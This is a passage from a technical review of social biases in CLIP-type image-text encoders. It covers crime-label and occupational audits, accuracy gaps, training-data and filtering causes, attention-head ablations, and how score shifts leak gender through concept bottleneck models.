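| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

The non-human labels almost vanished, with no group above 0.2% on either FairFace or UTKFace. Crime labels remained common, but the order of the groups changed completely. White people had the highest rate in one *DataComp* model and the lowest in the other.

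In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) kept OpenAI's seven harmful labels but replaced the fourteen race and gender labels with "human being". They ran 14 models on portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, who all wore the same grey T-shirt, kept a neutral expression and reported their own race and gender. The portraits are well controlled, but only 108 of the people are Latino, and the researchers used a single prompt template.

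Without race labels, the order of the groups was closer to the familiar stereotype. One of the smaller models, a ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million image-text pairs, labelled 89% of Black men, 84% of Latino men, 63% of White men and 42% of Asian men "criminal". Among women, the rates ranged from 44% for Black women to 7% for Asian women. The men's rates are far above the 16.5% that OpenAI found for men, presumably because the model had only one harmless label to choose. The change in order suggests that the race labels may have distorted OpenAI's ranking, but the photographs and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the labels' effect.

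More training data had opposite effects in small and large models. When the training set grew to two billion pairs, the ViT-B/16 model's rate for Black men fell to 49%. Birhane and colleagues report that "criminal" became 65% more frequent for Black men and 69% more frequent for Latino men in the larger ViT-L models, but 20% and 47% less frequent in the smaller ViT-B models. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the rate for Black men in ViT-B/32 fell from 99.5% to 79.6%. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) had examined only the ViT-L architecture, so it could not have found this difference between small and large models.

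All these models assign crime labels to many people whose portraits have nothing to do with crime. Which race receives them most often depends on the model and the competing labels. OpenAI's model strongly associated Black people with non-human labels, but *DataComp*'s model showed no such association. Birhane and colleagues are unclear about the non-human labels, because they describe the scores for those labels as close to zero but also write that the models chose them.

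### Occupations and gender

The evidence for associations between gender and occupation is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues tested for them on photographs of members of the US Congress, which are useful because everyone pictured has the same job. They gave CLIP a list of 300 occupations and kept every label whose probability passed a threshold. With the threshold at 4%, the most probable labels for both women and men included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

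An application that shows only the top labels would hide those weak associations. A concept bottleneck model may still use them, because its head receives all the scores and can give weight to even the low ones.

The researchers also tested CLIP with a list of labels that commercial image-recognition services had returned for the same photographs. At the 4% threshold, CLIP gave "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and labels about hair more often to women. Contrary to the stereotype, it gave "judge" more often to women. At the 0.5% threshold, the labels typical of men included "suit" and "tie", which may simply be accurate descriptions of their clothes.

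Hamidieh and colleagues ran a broader audit, using 374 words that covered occupations, behaviour, crime, religion and other subjects. They put each word into a phrase such as "a photo of a nurse", used each of four CLIP-type models to retrieve the 100 FairFace portraits that best matched it, and measured how evenly the results were spread across groups. Across the models, the gender split was by far the most uneven for occupations.

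The audit focused on a large model from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, trained on two billion image-text pairs. More than half of the model's top 100 portraits for "homemaker" were of Indian women, who make up about a fourteenth of the portrait set, which is balanced by race and gender. The top portraits for "CEO" were mainly of White men. The model associated "ambitious" with men (effect size 0.53) and "bossy" with women (0.60). The occupational words with the strongest associations were "delivery man" for men and "princess" for women, but these are less informative because the words themselves specify a gender.

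Konavoor and colleagues compared 220 cropped faces with phrases about work. In four CLIP encoders, the average gap between male and female faces was 1.84 to 2.00 times the gap expected from random groupings of the faces. The phrases leaning most towards men included "firefighter" and "engineer", and those leaning most towards women included "nurse" and "librarian". But when the paper averages the results by type of work, domestic labour leans towards men and technical labour towards women, which is hard to reconcile with those phrases. The paper also gives the number of phrases as both 150 and 320. Its list of top phrases agrees with other audits, but its numbers are too unreliable to show how large the bias is.

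In a larger and more recent test, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) classified 25,416 FACET photographs of people at work into 42 occupations. It found statistically significant gender disparities for 19 occupations and age disparities for 7. Some of these disparities could come from differences in the groups' clothing, tools or workplaces, which is less of a problem with portraits.

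The pattern also appears in models that don't score whole pictures. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) studied SteerViT, which highlights the part of a picture that fits a phrase. The researchers arranged four people in a grid and gave the model occupations that nothing in the picture indicated. SteerViT picked out a woman 25 percentage points more often for stereotypically female occupations than for stereotypically male ones with FairFace portraits, and 28 points more often with synthetic people. Three other models with different designs, CLIPSeg, SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, showed even stronger occupational stereotypes.

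These studies used different pictures, words and measures, so their effect sizes can't be ranked. The direction of the effects is fairly consistent, though, with a few exceptions such as "judge". Occupation is therefore the best-supported kind of social association in these models, particularly since it appears in portraits, where no workplace is visible.

### Race, pleasantness and character

Evidence on race is more mixed. Hamidieh and colleagues found that in OpenCLIP, "terrorist" was closer to Middle Eastern faces than to other faces, by 1.05 standard deviations in one word list and 1.11 in another. The crime word most strongly associated with Black people was "felon", with an effect size of 0.37, and the one most strongly associated with White people was "psychopath", with 0.32. In these results, the association between Middle Eastern people and terrorism is much stronger than any general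 link between one race and crime.

Of the four models, OpenCLIP had the most even results by race and the least even by gender, while a CLIP model that other researchers had modified to reduce gender bias showed the reverse. Hamidieh and colleagues take this as evidence that correcting one bias can worsen another. The comparison is suggestive, but the modified model used a different encoder (ViT-B/16) from the unmodified OpenAI model (ViT-B/32), which may explain part of the difference.

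They also argue that any association must come from the model, because the pictures show only faces. That seems too strong, since FairFace portraits still differ in expression, lighting, facial hair and headwear.

Azizi and colleagues found that SteerViT picked out Black people more often for crime words than for occupations, by 4.7 points with FairFace portraits and 9.2 with synthetic people. In four other models that locate things in pictures, including the CLIP-based CLIPSeg, the difference was between −1.0 and 0.6 points. Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to the layers that SteerViT adds for steering, so the finding is weak evidence about the concept scores of contrastive models.

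*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, the largest study of valence (pleasantness), covered 131 CLIP models and found no simple pattern in racial bias. About 79% of its results went in the direction that psychologists find in people, but that figure includes comparisons of flowers with insects and of musical instruments with weapons, which gave the strongest effects.

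When the study scored pictures of people against pleasant and unpleasant words, the setup closest to a concept score, the average effects for race and age went the other way. Pictures of Black people were closer to pleasant words than pictures of White people were, and pictures of older people were closer than those of younger people. Results varied a lot between models, so a particular encoder may still have the familiar bias. An average over race alone can also hide differences between groups such as Black women and Black men. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines pleasant and unpleasant associations for such combined groups.

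Hausladen and colleagues used synthetic faces, which are well suited to studying combined groups because expression and lighting stay fixed while race and gender change. They scored the faces on eight sets of trait words from social psychology, with one set each for warmth, competence, positive and negative "agency" (social and economic success), positive and negative "communion" (which includes sincerity), and progressive and conservative beliefs.

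When frowning, Black women had the lowest scores of the six groups on every set except negative agency, including positive and negative communion and progressive and conservative beliefs. This pattern looks more like a weak match with trait words in general than a link to unpleasant traits. Black women with the broadest smiles, however, had the highest competence scores of any group. Competence scores fell with age for women, most steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly constant for men.

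The patterns for Black women, like the other group differences, were not clear in FairFace or UTKFace. The experiment covered only one CLIP variant and 100 starting faces, and swapping a face for another from the same group changed the scores more than changing a face's race or gender did. So there is good evidence that race and gender affect this model's trait scores, but not that other encoders treat Black women the same way.

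Some of these judgements resemble human ones. Girrbach and colleagues describe a study that compared models' ratings of 1,004 face images with people's ratings on 34 attributes. Models trained on larger datasets reproduced more of the subtle, subjective associations that people make. A score for "trustworthy" may therefore match people's ratings and still be wrong about the person pictured.

### Unequal accuracy for everyday things

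Hall and colleagues tested whether models recognise ordinary things equally well in pictures of women and men. They took 25,215 images from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and used 408 concepts that each appeared in at least 50 images of each gender. They tested CLIP and two models that build on it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which assigns a concept to every pixel.

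For many concepts, all three models had substantial gaps in average precision between pictures of women and pictures of men, and the gap for a given concept often ran in the same direction across models. The models recognised neckties more easily in pictures of men, for example. Averaged over all the concepts, the models looked almost equally good for women and men, because gaps favouring women and gaps favouring men cancelled out.

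The researchers checked their results on the same objects in COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. For CLIP, 20 objects had a gap of more than five points in the same direction in both datasets, and for Detic 15 did. Audits rarely replicate results this directly for individual concepts. But the COCO sample had only 1,412 images for 76 objects, so some of its estimates must rest on few pictures. And if neckties are more common on men in both datasets, that difference in frequency alone could produce the same gap in both.

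Hall and colleagues found other possible causes in the images and labels. Annotators counted different things as neckties in pictures of men and women, and hair was more prominent in pictures of one group than the other. The gaps also tended to match gender associations in word2vec, an older set of word embeddings trained on news articles. That is consistent with the models learning stereotypes from language, but word2vec and the photographs may also both reflect who actually wears what.

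The researchers also examined calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If two pictures are equally likely to contain a necktie, a well-calibrated model should be equally confident about both, whether they show a woman or a man. Detic and LSeg had different calibration errors for women and men on many concepts. It is unclear which group had the better calibration, because the researchers interpret a larger error for men as better calibration for men, when it should mean worse. They left CLIP out of this test because its similarities are not probabilities. This omission matters for the study of concept scores because average precision cannot detect a constant score shift between groups.

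Accuracy can also vary with race. *DataComp* used its models to label gender in FairFace. The model trained on filtered web images labelled 20.7% of Black men as women, compared with 4.3% of Middle Eastern men. Adding outside images to the training data reduced the error for Black men to 10.8%.

The most stable gap is between rich and poor households. It can affect the score for a concept such as "a stove" even when nobody is in the picture. Researchers usually measure it on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. *DataComp* found lower accuracy for poorer households, and the gap was larger in models with higher average accuracy. This trend did not appear on GeoDE, a dataset that represents six world regions equally, so geography alone probably doesn't explain it. Greene and colleagues had found that photographs of poorer homes came out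 as less pleasant in CLIP's scores for pleasant and unpleasant words.

### Newer encoders

Google's SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP 2, are widely used alternatives to CLIP. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports accuracy on Dollar Street by income group. The gap between the best and worst groups was 32.0 points for one large version of the original SigLIP and 31.1 points for the matching SigLIP 2 model. Across all the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models compared, the gap ranged from 28.1 to 33.3 points, so neither larger models nor better training narrowed it much.

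A measure of gender bias improved much more from SigLIP to SigLIP 2. It tests whether a model matches pictures of random objects, such as cars, more often with men or with women. The large SigLIP model matched about 85.5% of the pictures with men. The large SigLIP 2 model matched about 57% with one gender, where 50% would be neutral. SigLIP 2's developers had adjusted the training data to balance the genders and weaken links between gender and occupation. The smaller models improved less, and one of them still matched about 69% of the pictures with one gender.

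This result doesn't show whether the score for "nurse" depends on who is in the picture. A model could match cars equally often with men and women and still give "nurse" a higher score on women's portraits. *SigLIP 2* reports no test of occupational associations, although its data changes were partly meant to reduce them.

Azizi and colleagues tested versions of SteerViT that use SigLIP and SigLIP 2 as the image encoder. Both picked out Black people more often for crime words than for occupations, by 4.5 and 4.3 points respectively. But SteerViT processes the phrase with a separate language model, RoBERTa, rather than SigLIP's text encoder, so these results are weak evidence of the similarities that SigLIP itself would compute.

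Multilingual versions of CLIP may have different biases in different languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three such models in ten languages. They concluded that all three had stronger gender bias than English-only models, but their tables do not support this. The most dramatic figure in the text is a gender skew of 2.58 for crime in NLLB-CLIP, but the paper's table of results by language lists 2.58 as the skew for race and 0.07 as the skew for gender. The comparison also depends on which English model is the baseline. Two English CLIP models scored 0.23 and 1.19 on the same measure, and the higher score exceeds the tables' figures for all three multilingual models. The skew measure also divides by a group's average similarity, so it can become very large when that average is close to zero.

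None of these audits includes Perception Encoder, which Meta released in 2025. There is good evidence that, in the newest encoders, the income gap persists and a general preference for men can be reduced, but it is still unclear whether their concept scores show the occupational associations found in CLIP.

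## Where the bias comes from: training data, filtering and attention heads

The audits' findings are most consistent for occupations and gender, and the training data is the obvious place to look for the cause. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. However, LAION-400M, a collection of similar size taken from a public archive of web pages, is open, and the OpenCLIP project has released several models trained on it. Researchers can therefore count what is in those models' training data and compare the counts with the scores.

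### Who appears in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues recovered about 376 million of the pairs and ran a detector that drew 277 million boxes around people. They dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender is too hard to make out at that size, and kept 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

There were too many people to label by hand, so the researchers had three multimodal language models label samples of several million boxes for gender and for race or ethnicity. They then trained two classifiers, mostly on cases where all three models agreed, and used them to label everyone else. The gender classifier was right on 97% of held-out images and on 90% of FACET, which people had labelled. The race classifier was right on 87% of held-out images, but the three models had agreed on these images too, so they are easier than most. A more informative check against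 human annotators showed that the race labels are about as good as a person's, and people label race only moderately well.

The race labels may have another weakness, because the researchers searched captions for related countries and terms to find enough training examples for each group. A classifier trained on these examples may learn the clothes and settings common in those pictures as well as people's looks. For example, if many pictures captioned with the name of a Middle Eastern country show soldiers, the classifier may label soldiers Middle Eastern too often.

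About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. Race is unclear in more than half. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, found a similar pattern in 79,902 faces from LAION's larger collections. One automatic classifier put the share of men at 57 to 61% and another at more than 70%, so it is clearer that men are the majority than how large that majority is. They also found angry expressions more often on men and happy ones more often on women. A model trained on these pictures could learn to connect women with smiling, and with words like "friendly" that go with smiles.

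To explain why "nurse" leans towards women, one has to look at which words appear with which people, because a surplus of men can't explain it alone. Girrbach and colleagues compared the people in images whose captions contain any of 63 crime words with the people in the dataset as a whole. Men's share was 57% higher in the crime-word images. If men made up half of the dataset, they would make up about 79% of those images. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, roughly triple, and that of Black people was 51% higher. The shares of Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were 13 to 20% higher, while those of White and East Asian people were 22% lower.

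When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture may be a suspect, a victim, a lawyer or an actor. CLIP's training objective doesn't distinguish between these roles, since it rewards any visual clue that helps to pick the right caption. The order of the groups also fits an audit of an OpenCLIP model by Hamidieh and colleagues, in which "terrorist" was associated with Middle Eastern faces much more strongly than any crime word was with Black faces. That model was trained on two billion LAION pairs, though, so the match is only suggestive.

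### From captions to scores

To connect the data with the models more directly, Girrbach and colleagues computed two numbers for each of about 2,600 words for social roles, occupations and traits. The first describes the data. Among the images whose caption contains the word and that show only women or only men, it is the share that show women. The second is the word's association effect size in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, where a positive value means that the word scores higher on pictures of women. They then fitted a straight line:

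effect size = a + b × (share of women)

The usual measure of how well such a line fits is

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line) / (squared distances from the mean)

with both sums running over all the words. It is 1 if every word lies on the line and 0 if knowing the share of women doesn't help at all.

Suppose four invented words have images that show women 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and effect sizes of −0.5, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.6 and predicts effect sizes of −0.48, −0.16, 0.16 and 0.48. The squared errors add up to 0.168 and the squared distances from the mean to 0.68, so R² is about 0.75. Most of the error comes from the third word, which the model associates with women much more strongly than the share of women in its images predicts.

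The result for real words depended on which pictures the researchers used to measure the model. These figures are for the larger of their two word lists.

| Pictures used to measure the model | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces, also used by Hausladen and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Phase, a set of annotated web photographs | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Images from LAION-400M itself | 0.84 | 0.71 |

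The fit was similar across 12 CLIP models and weaker for the other word list, which has more general words such as adjectives. The 0.57 is probably the most relevant figure for whether a face alone changes a score. Images from LAION-400M also show the clothes and workplaces that accompany each gender in the training data, so part of the 0.71 may come from CLIP correctly recognising a uniform. The model may also have seen those images in training.

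This is strong evidence that CLIP's gender associations follow its captions. The line accounts for 57 to 71% of the variation between words, but this doesn't mean that balancing the captions would remove that share of the bias. R² also doesn't measure how strongly a given imbalance affects the scores, because it would be the same if every effect size were half as large.

The evidence is also correlational, because nobody trained a second CLIP on the same images with the genders balanced and compared the two. The captions came before the model, so the model can't have caused them, but both could reflect something else, such as sentences that link nurses with women in captions for pictures with nobody in them. Words that specify a gender can also raise R², even though they are weak evidence about stereotypes. "Princess", which is on Hamidieh and colleagues' list, should be female in both the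 data and the model, and a few such words at each end of the line can improve the fit.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect links could explain some of the remaining 29 to 43% of the variance, with a word picking up a gender from other words that often appear near it. "Stethoscope" could become more female because captions about nurses mention it, even if the pictures captioned "stethoscope" are evenly split. Curved relationships explain little, since replacing the line with a curve raised R² by only one to three points. The researchers also mention bias amplification by the model, but only uneven amplification could be part of the remainder, because amplifying every association equally would make the line steeper without changing R². Some of the remainder must be noise from mistaken gender labels, words with several meanings, and words that barely passed the minimum of 100 appearances.

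For race, the same test was inconclusive because too few words appear often enough with people who aren't White. Black people account for about 7% of the boxes, and other groups for less. Of 100 images captioned with a given word, seven might show a Black person and one or two might show someone from a smaller group, so a single mislabelled image could double or halve the smaller group's share. Girrbach and colleagues recommend testing race in controlled experiments with rebalanced data. The crime-word result shows that the captions are skewed by race, but no one has measured how much of that skew carries over to the scores.

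### Filtering

Web data needs cleaning, and the usual tool is another image-text model. LAION's builders used OpenAI's CLIP to score every image against its caption and discarded pairs below a threshold of about 0.3. This gives bias a way to pass from one model to the next. Suppose that CLIP gives 0.31 to a picture of a female nurse with the caption "nurse" and 0.29 to an equally clear picture of a male nurse. The filter keeps the first and drops the second, and a model trained on what is left sees fewer male nurses than the web contains. I̶n̶ *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*

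Ghate and colleagues describe an audit by Hong and colleagues (2024), which found that CLIP-based filters excluded data about marginalised groups more often than data about well-represented Western groups.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* makes the broadest comparison of datasets. It fitted a regression to the 3,406 effect sizes from its 131 CLIP models, with dataset family, dataset size, architecture and number of parameters as predictors. Only dataset family had a significant effect. Effect sizes were on average 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN, 0.36 higher for those trained on *DataComp*'s datasets and 0.33 higher for those trained on LAION than for models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers replaced people's names with a placeholder. DFN's makers trained a neural network to select the best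 pairs, and the paper concludes that filtering for performance tends to increase bias.

I doubt that the regression supports so general a conclusion.

The tests measure pleasantness, not occupations, and some don't involve people at all. A model that recognizes pictures better links flowers more strongly with pleasant words, which counts as more bias in the regression. Some average effects for race and age were also opposite to the human pattern, so a rise from −0.3 to 0 would count as an increase in bias even though the association had disappeared. DFN and *DataComp*'s datasets both come from the same pool, CommonPool, whose own coefficient is 0.40. One selection method was associated with a higher coefficient than the pool's and the other with a slightly lower one, which suggests that the kind of filter matters more than filtering itself.

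Filtered data looks better on another measure. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on classifying celebrities as blond or not. It measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour, which is typically blond men. Models trained on the larger DFN dataset averaged 86.2%, the best result for any dataset. Both findings can be true, because a model that recognises hair colour more accurately makes fewer mistakes on blond men but may still associate certain people with pleasant words. Neither study tests whether filtering changes the score for "nurse" on a woman's portrait.

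In both studies, though, using a bigger network did not fix the bias. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between encoders that differed only in size. The larger encoder did worse on the hair test in 16 of them, and was about half a point worse on average across all 26.

### More data

Findings on the amount of data conflict. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* found no significant effect of dataset size, and contrasts this with a study of nine CLIP models by Berg and colleagues (2022), in which more data went with less gender bias. The null result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most dataset families come in only a few sizes, so a regression that already accounts for the family has little left from which to estimate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst group on the hair test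 rose with dataset size (rank correlation 0.57), although larger datasets may also differ in other ways.

Comparing LAION-400M with LAION's two-billion-pair set is cleaner, because both come from the same source. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* found more hateful content in the larger set's captions. In the audit by Birhane and colleagues, however, moving to the larger set made crime labels more common for Black and Latino men in large encoders but less common in small ones.

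Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) conclude in *Data Matters Most* that the larger training set made OpenCLIP more biased, but the results in their table are mixed. Across two encoder sizes, two sets of pictures, and skew by gender and by race for three kinds of label, there are 24 comparisons. Skew rises in 14 and falls in 10. Racial skew in crime labels rises in three of four comparisons, and more than doubles in one. But skew here is a ratio between groups' rates, and the models gave crime labels to only 3 to 8% of the pictures, so a few pictures can change it substantially.

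The paper also concludes that LAION's data gives better gender fairness than OpenAI's at the same size. But the table shows the opposite for crime labels on FairFace in the larger encoder, where the gender skew is 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION's. The data source may well matter, but there is only one model for each combination, and two training runs on identical data might also differ.

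More data may affect subtle associations differently from crude ones. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models and found that human-like impressions of traits that aren't visible in a face, such as trustworthiness, emerged only in models trained on the largest dataset. The more widely people shared an impression, the more strongly the models reproduced it. The reason may be that a larger sample of the same web contains associations in the same proportions but gives the model enough examples to learn the rarer ones. If so, adding more of the same data probably would not remove an association that the captions contain.

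### Attention heads

The training data can explain why a model learned an association, but not where the model keeps it. Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, small units that gather information from different patches. Before the final rescaling, the image's embedding is a sum of what each head and the other parts of the network add to it, so a concept score is also a sum:

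v · t = (contribution of head 1) · t + (contribution of head 2) · t + … + (the rest) · t

A gap between women's and men's average scores splits up in the same way. The bias is localised if a few heads account for most of the gap, and diffuse if many heads each add a little.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* looked for biased attention heads in a large encoder with 384 heads, using FACET's photographs of people at work. For each occupation, the researchers averaged each head's contribution to the image embedding and compared the result with text embeddings of the occupation and of phrases such as "female person". They flagged a head if its average contribution aligned clearly with one gender and was also somewhat related to the occupation. They then used mean ablation, which replaces a flagged head's contribution with its average over all the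 images and so removes the information it adds about any particular image.

The researchers measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the model's predictions are distributed identically for women and men and 1 if gender and prediction are perfectly related. Ablating four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. In ten repetitions, ablating four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The researchers had tuned their selection thresholds on the same images to minimize V, which exaggerates the effect, but the drop is large compared with the variation among random heads.

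The fall of 0.019 is small, but the share of the bias it represents depends on what the 0.381 measures. It can't be an average over the 19 occupations with significant gender disparities, because only two of those exceed 0.381 and the fifth highest is 0.255. If it was instead computed over all the photographs at once, it includes real differences in who does which job in FACET. Even a perfect classifier would then have a V above zero, and the four heads could account for more than 5% of the bias.

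The effect is clearer in single occupations. Before the ablation, the model labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses. Afterwards, the figures were 55.3% and 36.7%, so the gap fell from 38.8 points to 18.6. Ablating one head in the last layer produced most of this change. The model also mistook female craftspeople for sellers more often than male ones, and the ablation reduced that gap from 24.4 points to 15.8. In these occupations, which are among the most biased, a handful of heads accounts for a substantial part of the gender effect. The ablation also lowered accuracy for actual nurses by 5.4 points.

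The method found almost nothing for age. Ablating three suspected heads moved V from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the largest age disparity, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247, and the model still recognised only 44.8% of the older guards, though this group had just 29 people. Age may be spread over many heads, or phrases like "older" may not identify the right ones well.

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) instead starts with heads that have a clear function. For each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models, an algorithm picked the five phrases that best described its output, and ChatGPT proposed a concept that covered them. Three other language models then judged whether each phrase fitted the concept. The head's concept consistency score is the number of phrases, from 0 to 5, that all three accepted. One head labelled "animals" scored 5, with phrases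 about a donkey, a penguin and a prairie grouse. Depending on the model, between 17% and 33% of the heads scored 5.

The researchers switched these heads off and measured gender and racial skew in the FairFace portraits returned by searches for 104 occupations. Gender skew fell in all six models, but in most of them only slightly. In one model it fell from 41.24 to 41.11, and the largest drop was from 43.02 to 39.17. Racial skew fell in five models and rose slightly in the sixth. On a second set of pictures, gender skew in one model rose from 0.81 to 2.03.

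Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads most important for performance are also the main contributors to social bias, but their evidence about bias is weak. They compared switching off these heads with switching off random ones for accuracy, but report no such comparison for bias. A damaged model may rank portraits less unevenly just because it ranks them less well. The largest fall in racial skew, from 64.61 to 55.55, came in a model whose accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, dropped from 68% to 52%. The heads they switched off in that model have labels such as "locations", "colors" and "animals", so they seem a less likely source of a racial stereotype.

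Small effects like these fit a diffuse bias but don't prove one. The FACET audit covered only the last four layers and apparently changed only what each head adds directly to the embedding, so each head's effect on later layers remained. Both studies also measured predicted classes or rankings, which can stay the same even when the scores change. Splitting the gap in the "nurse" score into the contributions of all 384 heads would be a more direct test, and would show whether the head that steers female doctors towards "nurse" also raises that score on a plain portrait.

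## How bias passes through a concept layer

The head of a concept bottleneck model can treat women and men differently only if their concept scores differ and the head's weights pass that difference on to its output. This can happen in four ways.

If a score shift raises the score for "a stove" in pictures of women, a head that counts stoves as evidence for "frying" will predict "frying" more readily for women. Proxy concepts can have the same effect even when the scores are correct. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, lists attributes such as "goatee", "wearing lipstick" and "wearing necktie", and correct values for these are enough to distinguish most of the men from most of the women. Information leakage can come from many scores at once, even when none of them is noticeably wrong. The head can also learn from the training labels to use the gender information it receives. If most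 of the people frying food in the training pictures are women, any sign of a woman is evidence for "frying".

Small differences in many concept scores can add up to substantial leakage. Suppose that 400 concepts each score 0.1 standard deviations higher for one gender, which is half of what psychologists call a small effect, and that the rest of their variation is independent. If we flip the sign of the concepts that score higher for men and add up all 400, the average sum differs between the genders by 40, with a standard deviation of √400 = 20. A cutoff halfway between the two averages then identifies gender correctly for 84% of people. An audit that tested the concepts one at a time could still easily pass all 400. Real scores aren't independent, so the 84% figure is only an illustration.

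### A case with three concepts

Let t be the evidence in a picture for the right answer, and let g be +1 for women and −1 for men. Three concepts with gender-neutral names all measure t, each with its own shift:

s₁ = t + 0.2g

s₂ = t − 0.1g

s₃ = t + 0.1g

No single score reveals gender, because a high s₁ can come from strong evidence or from a woman in the picture. Subtracting s₂ from s₁ cancels the evidence, and the result, s₁ − s₂ = 0.3g, depends only on gender. Deleting s₁, the most biased of the three scores, does little to hide gender, because s₃ − s₂ = 0.2g still reveals it for everyone.

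Whether the head's output depends on gender is a matter of its weights. With weights of 1 on s₁ and 2 on s₂, the shifts cancel and the output is 3t. With a weight of 1 on each, it is 2t + 0.1g. If the head predicts the class whenever this sum exceeds 1, a woman needs evidence of 0.45 and a man needs 0.55. In general, if δⱼ is the shift in concept j and wⱼ is its weight, gender enters the output through the sum

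w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + w₃δ₃ + …

so large shifts can cancel and tiny ones can accumulate.

Training fits the head's weights to the labels. If the labels follow t exactly, the best weights on s₁ and s₂ are 1/3 and 2/3, which cancel the shifts. If the labels instead follow t + 0.3g, weights of 4/3 and −1/3 reproduce them exactly, with a gender effect larger than the shift in any single score. If s₁ is deleted and the head is retrained, it can still reproduce the bias, because 2s₃ − s₂ also equals t + 0.3g. But the absolute weights now add up to 3 instead of 1.67, so a head with a penalty on its weights would probably reproduce the bias less fully.

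The head can rely on gender even when the labels are fair. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), point out that noise in one concept's score shrinks that concept's weight and also distorts the weights of the others. Suppose the labels depend only on a concept's true value t, which averages 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, with a variance of 1 within each gender. If the head's input included t itself, gender would add nothing. If the input is instead a noisy score s = t + noise, where the noise also has a variance of 1, the best estimate of t is 0.5s + 0.25g, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men. Gender improves the estimate because s measures t imperfectly. More accurate concept scores would therefore reduce the head's reliance on gender even if the training pictures stayed just as unbalanced.

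Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also treat concepts and confounders (background factors correlated with the label) as directions in CLIP's embedding space. They prove that the bias of a linear classifier built on one concept grows with the inner product of the concept and confounder directions, and is zero only if the two are perpendicular. When the confounder is gender, this inner product is the score shift. They expect a handful of concepts that differ in meaning from the confounder to carry little of its bias. For gender, a concept's name doesn't reliably show whether this holds, since the score for "nurse" depends on gender even though the word doesn't specify one.

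### Recovering the embedding from the scores

The example had only two unknowns, so three scores were enough to recover gender. Real vocabularies are often large enough that their scores can recover the image's whole embedding.

In models that feed CLIP's scores directly to the head, the scores are s = T x, where x is the image embedding, with d numbers, and T is a matrix with one row per concept, holding that concept's text embedding. Suppose that every possible change in x changes at least one score. T then has full column rank, and one can compute the embedding from the scores:

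x = (TᵀT)⁻¹ Tᵀ s

A linear gender probe predicts gender from the sign of u · x + c, where x is an embedding, u is a vector of weights and c is a constant. Substituting the formula for x gives a probe on the scores, with weights T(TᵀT)⁻¹u, that makes the same prediction for every picture. The same holds if the scores are standardised first, because standardising is also reversible.

Full column rank requires at least as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions, d. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions in ViT-B/16 and 768 in ViT-L/14, according to *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025). Tong and colleagues had 1,976 concepts before their last filtering step, and Tapli and colleagues used 4,751 for ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. With that many different phrases, full rank is likely, though not guaranteed.

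Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs. It reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.99, so the embeddings clearly contain gender information. They also broke the embeddings down into nameable features and strengthened each one separately. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and strengthening "blonde" moved it towards female. The classifier therefore relies partly on proxies that a concept vocabulary might also contain.

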